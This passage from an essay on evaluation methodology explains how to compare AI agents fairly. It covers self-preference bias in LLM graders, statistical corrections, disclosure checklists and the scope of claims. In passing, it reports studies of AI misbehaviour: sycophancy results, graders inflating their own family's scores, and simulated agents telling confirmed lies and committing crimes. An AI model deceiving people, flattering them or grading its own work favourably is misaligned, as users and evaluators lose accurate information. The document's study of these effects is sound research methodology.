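GPT-5.2 scores 15 points above Opus in one format and 15 points below it in the other. Even with only 70 sycophancy questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point swing. Some of it may be a real change in behaviour, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer. Some may come from a judge that is more lenient with Opus's prose. The experiment changed the format and the scoring together, so it can't separate these explanations. Having people grade a sample of each model's open-ended answers could help.

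### Whether model graders favour their own family

A grader may score its own family's answers higher because they are better, rather than because it is biased towards them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for not separating these two causes, since they compared the scores a grader gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers. One solution is to have different graders score the same answers.

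Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with older open-weight models from four families. Each grader compared pairs of answers written by other models. Qwen graders gave Qwen models' answers 62.0% of the available points, while graders from the other families gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was positive for every family, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7. The older method would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen, the strongest family, and almost none for Yi, the weakest.

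Part of this preference seems to be for familiar text. Answers from their own family were easier for graders to predict word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The graders also reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Newer models show a similar preference for their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

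A preference this strong can reorder models even when eight graders vote. Across all graders, Sol finished just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with an average place of 4.30 against 4.39. Without each model's ranking of its own answers, Sonnet leads with about 4.5 to Sol's 4.7. But Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their data can't show that Sol was wrong about its own answers. They also found that graders favored their own family by 1.27 places, but this figure includes the graders' own answers.

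Code provides an objective check, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted how often a grader said code had passed a test it had failed. This is the false-positive rate from the formula, calculated separately for each model that wrote code. GPT-5's rate was about 20 times as high for its own code as for code from other developers' models. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes (97% of its verdicts were correct). The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the largest Qwen model showed no preference for its own code.

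Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five graders as the reference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. GPT-5's grading raised its own score by more than 4 points. Its lead over Gemma 3 27B would be almost 14 points larger with GPT-5 as the grader than with Gemma. The Llama graders, however, were less likely to overrate their own answers than answers from other families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, among older models, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

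Many graders, but not all, therefore prefer their own model family, and this preference varies too much between graders for a single correction to work. These experiments used answers, conversations and code, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a grader reads the long record of an agent's actions.

### Controls for uneven grading

The logged state of the environment is the best check wherever it can settle the question. A ledger shows whether an agent had credits, and a file system shows whether it deleted a file. Researchers should apply the same check to every model's trials, including those that the grader did not flag.

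When logs can't be used to check a judgement, researchers can use graders from several families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among graders from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate graders mattered more than including many families. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of families on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family.

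If each model's own family is excluded from its panel of graders, different graders score different models. If Claude graders are stricter than GPT graders, for example, GPT models will be graded more strictly than Claude models. It is better to have the same graders score every model and to choose them from families outside the comparison.

Hiding the model's name is easy but does little to stop graders favouring their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues told graders which model had written each answer, this preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Style can also reveal the author. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social networks, word choice alone identified, with 92% accuracy, which of five models was behind an agent. A grader may also favour its own answers without recognising them, because it prefers text that resembles its own.

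Human labels make it possible to measure a grader's errors and correct for them. People label a random sample of each model's trials, including unflagged ones, without seeing the model's name or the grader's verdict. Rearranging the formula then gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the second model in the opening example, this is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. Each model needs its own labels, because an average over all models would hide differences in how the grader treats them. The labels also need a clear rule, because people disagree too. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two of the annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs.

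The precision of the correction depends on how many trials people label. If they label 100 trials as innocent and the grader had flagged 10 of those, the estimated false-positive rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. That error alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, as much as the false gap between the two models. With 400 innocent trials, this uncertainty falls to about 3 points.

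## How to report a difference between models

A reader who sees "Model A beat Model B by 6 points" can't tell whether A would still lead in another harness, on a second run or with a different grader. Researchers can answer some of these questions by disclosing how they got the result. For the rest, they have to limit the claim to what their design supports.

### What a reader needs to know

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a *Harness Card* with every agent score. The card has seven parts: execution (where the agent runs, with its limits on steps and time), tools, context, scheduling (the agent's loop, retries and stopping rules), observability (what the harness logs), verification (how it checks the agent's output) and governance (what the agent may do without approval). Readers can compare two cards to see where the set-ups differ.

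The card leaves out most details about the model and the scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers more of them. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, and it recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings, and keeping full logs. The table lists what a comparison of agents should disclose and whether each document explicitly calls for it.

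| Item | What to state | Harness Card | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host, safeguards, dates of the first and last trial | No | Partly |
| Harness | Name and version, retry and stopping rules, how it shortens the history | Partly | Partly |
| Tools and environment | Tool definitions, internet access, operating system, memory | Mostly | No |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and task wording | No | Yes |
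| Reasoning and sampling | Effort level, temperature, tokens used | No | Mostly |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, money and time, and how many trials reached each limit | Partly | No |
| Trials | Number of tasks, trials per task | No | Yes |
| Failed trials | Number by cause for each model, and whether they count as wrong, dropped or rerun | No | Partly |
| Grader | Method, grader model and prompt, error rates for each model | Partly | Mostly |
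| Cost | Tokens and money per trial, with the prices used | No | No |

Even the card's harness fields don't include a version number. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who benchmark graphics chips don't compare scores from different driver generations, and the harness version matters for the same reason. Failed trials need their own row because Claude Opus 4.7 ranked above or below GPT-5.5 depending on how Starace counted them.

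Dates matter because some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Default settings can change too. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran each model in its provider's default configuration and listed only the provider, the maximum reply length and the timeout. If a provider later changes its default reasoning effort, nobody can repeat the experiment from that description. Readers also couldn't guess whether the change would raise or lower the score, since higher effort lowered accuracy in most of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons.

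Official guidance covers agents unevenly. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that includes agent systems, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, to release transcripts, and to qualify claims. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft but excludes agent evaluations from its scope, though the Network considers many of its own practices applicable to them.

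A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has a larger gap. It provides templates only for datasets and models, and it defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the harness and any classifiers that screen requests. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their classifiers, could therefore have identical documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. For now, anyone comparing agents has to combine several documents.

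### Matching the claim to the design

A broad claim can be false even with full disclosure. The table lists four claims, from narrowest to broadest, and the minimum a researcher should do before making each one.

| Claim | Example wording | Minimum design |
|---|---|---|
| This configuration scored higher | "A in harness H scored 6 points higher than B in harness J" | One run of each on the same tasks, with full disclosure |
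| This model did better in this harness | "A solved more of these tasks than B in harness H" | Same harness, settings and tasks; repeated trials on at least some tasks; an interval for the paired difference that excludes zero |
| This model did better across harnesses | "A solved more than B in both harnesses" | At least two harnesses that differ in something important; two runs of each pairing; a clear lead for the same model in each |
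| This family differs | "A's family did better than B's at this work" | At least three models per family, matched by tier and date; an interval calculated from the differences between matched models |

Two matched pairs would not be enough for the last claim, because hardly any result would give a 95% interval that excludes zero. The interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average difference with two pairs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

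A researcher who tests five models from each family in a single harness may write about families, but should name the harness. Every claim should also specify the kind of task. For example, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in Codex on 642 repaired coding tasks. Reporting this result as "Claude is better at coding" would extend it to the whole model family and omit both the harnesses and the specific tasks.

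### Rewriting "Claude was the safest"

Fortune's article on Emergence World, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), had a headline that called Claude "the safest" and said Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. Akkil and colleagues, who ran the simulation, write that they "make no statistical claims about model rankings" and that they didn't design the study to rank models for deployment.

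The name is easy to correct. "Claude" suggests a whole family, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part, as Angelo's article says further down.

"The safest" is a bigger problem, because which town is safest depends on the outcome measured. The Claude town had no crimes, but it also had 18 confirmed lies, the most of any town. Akkil and colleagues point out that their two safety measures give conflicting results for this town. A headline calling Claude the least honest would be no better supported. The Claude agents told about 1.2 confirmed lies a day over 15 days, while the Grok agents told four in about four days. In the mixed town, Gemini agents told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies and the two Claude agents told none.

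The part about Grok is accurate for the published run, but putting the crimes next to the extinction suggests that one caused the other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents mostly ran out of energy.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published figures from one run of each, so those figures support a claim of the first kind:

> Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes in one simulated town, while Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 in another

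This version has 20 words, three fewer than the original, so lack of space doesn't justify the original wording. The article's first paragraph should add that repeated runs gave broadly similar results and that the Claude town had the most confirmed lies.

Publishing the crime count from every repeat might justify a stronger headline. Suppose there were four towns for each model, and every Claude town had fewer crimes than every Gemini town. Chance alone would separate the two groups completely, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. The headline could then be "Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents commit fewer crimes than Gemini 3 Flash agents in a simulated town". A journalist would need results from several Claude models to write about Claude in general, and results from more than one kind of test to write about safety in general.

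### A design for a small budget

Many researchers will object that they can't afford grids and repeats. Running four models in three harnesses, with five trials on each of 500 tasks, takes 30,000 trials. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, or $1.84 each. At that price, the grid would cost about $55,000. The International Network acknowledges the problem and leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritize.

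The objection is a good reason to make narrower claims, but not to disclose less. Most of the information on the disclosure list is already in the researcher's configuration files. A grid can also be cheap to run if its tasks are cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid about 12 cents per trial, and the 800 trials of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the minimal and full harnesses cost $91.

For two models, a reasonable small design is as follows.

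| Step | Trials per model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test on 10 separate tasks | 10 | Find interface faults |
| One trial on each of 200 tasks in a simple harness | 200 | Estimate the difference |
| Rerun of 50 of those tasks, chosen at random | 50 | Measure variation between runs |
| One trial on each of 100 of the tasks in a second harness | 100 | Check for a large change in the difference |

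Testing both models takes 720 trials, which would cost about $86 at Zhang and colleagues' average price and $1,325 at Kapoor and colleagues'. With the variances from the earlier invented example, the difference between the models in the first harness has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the design has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 10 points. The second harness is only a rough check, because the change in that gap from one harness to the other has a standard error of at least 7 points. Only a change of about 14 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

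The design can therefore support the second claim in the table when the gap is large, but it can rarely support the third. A researcher who can't afford the full design should drop the second harness first and name the remaining harness in the claim. A researcher with money for only one run can still make the first claim.

The Princeton researchers run every task five times and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. That makes sense for their purpose, which was to measure how consistent an agent is. But the same number of trials gives a more precise estimate of the average gap between two models when spread over more tasks.

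### Presenting the result

Suppose a researcher carries out this design on two invented models. The result could read:

> In the first harness, A solved 142 of 200 tasks and B solved 124, a difference of 9 points (95% interval 2 to 16). A alone solved 38 tasks and B alone solved 20, so their outcomes differed on 29% of tasks. When we reran 50 of the tasks, each model's own outcome changed on 12 (24%). In the second harness, A led by 5 points on 100 tasks (95% interval −5 to 15).

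The rerun figure shows that most disagreements between A and B are of a kind that also appears when either model is rerun. A's lead depends on the imbalance between 38 and 20. The researcher includes the last sentence to avoid claiming a lead across harnesses, where the interval includes zero.

Readers need an interval for the difference as well as one for each score, because the scores' intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. It concludes from their overlapping intervals that there may be no reason to think one is better. That is right for those scores, since the p-value would be 0.125 even if the second model had correctly answered every question the first did plus four more.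 But if the second model had answered 90 correctly, including all of the first model's 83, the p-value for the difference would be 0.016, although the two intervals would still overlap (74 to 89 and 83 to 94).

When a study covers several models and harnesses, it should report how many pairs of models change order between harnesses, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, along with the size of the leads. They also suggest reporting partial eta-squared for the interaction between model and harness. This is the interaction's share of the variation left after removing their average effects, with the rest due to differences between runs. It is 0.92 for their grid. They caution that small grids inflate this figure and that it can be high even when no models change order, so it can't replace reporting the reversals.

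Reporting several outcomes is usually more informative than reporting one score. The Princeton researchers found in τ-bench transcripts that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a pass rate doesn't reveal. A company choosing a refund agent would want to know how often each agent makes this error, along with its pass rate and cost. If researchers combine outcomes into one score, they should also publish the separate results and their weights.

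Measuring many outcomes also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. Akkil and colleagues measured eleven aspects of each town. The Claude town passed the most new constitutional articles (32), the Gemini town had the densest network of relationships, and the mixed town used the widest range of tools, although seven of its ten agents died. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could make any of the three look like the most successful society.

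### Fixing the plan and releasing the logs

Researchers can guard against this by writing an analysis plan before seeing any results. The International Network describes such *preregistration* as best practice, and recommends reviewing and approving the planned experiments before work on the model begins. For a comparison of agents, the plan should list the models, the harness versions, the tasks, the number of trials and the main outcome. It should also specify how the researchers will grade trials and count failed ones, since either choice can reverse a ranking. Researchers may still explore the data afterwards, as Starace did in proposing that a model's family determines whether a multi-agent harness helps, but they should label such findings as exploratory.

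A plan can't show how many trial runs came before the published one. The International Network suggests tagging every log as a debugging, development or final run. If researchers publish the tags, readers can check whether the final run was the first of its kind or the best of several.

Released logs also let other people find mistakes. Outside researchers explained the deaths in Emergence World by reading its released logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their logs, about 2.5 billion tokens. They had already found, through an automated search, that one customer-service harness leaked data that invalidated its results. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the harness. Nobody can read logs of this size in full, so NIST encourages evaluators to say how they reviewed their transcripts.

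Some material should stay private. ISED recommends withholding dangerous technical content, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might train on. Agent logs contain the tasks and often the solutions, so publishing them can spoil a benchmark for later models. A researcher can release the logs for some tasks and give independent reviewers access to the rest.

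### When a developer or vendor runs the comparison

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer of the model they test. They should state who paid for the trials, whether a developer provided free access, and whether it could review the results before publication. A developer's employee may follow every rule in the plan and still favour the company's model through earlier choices, such as which rivals to include, which benchmarks to publish and how long to spend tuning each prompt.

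Emergence AI, which Angelo describes as an enterprise AI startup, has no obvious reason to prefer Claude to Grok. But its chief executive and the simulation's other co-creators used the results to argue that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", and a company that builds agent systems for businesses could benefit if customers agree. Readers should therefore be more careful with the conclusion that testing models in isolation is inadequate than with the ranking of the towns.

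A conflict of interest isn't evidence that a result is wrong. When Cursor blocked access to leaked answers, its own model lost more points than Claude did. Cursor's commercial interest can hardly explain that finding. Results that favour the tester need more support. A developer can provide some by inviting its rivals to choose the settings for their own models before the trials, and by paying an independent group to rerun a random sample of the tasks.
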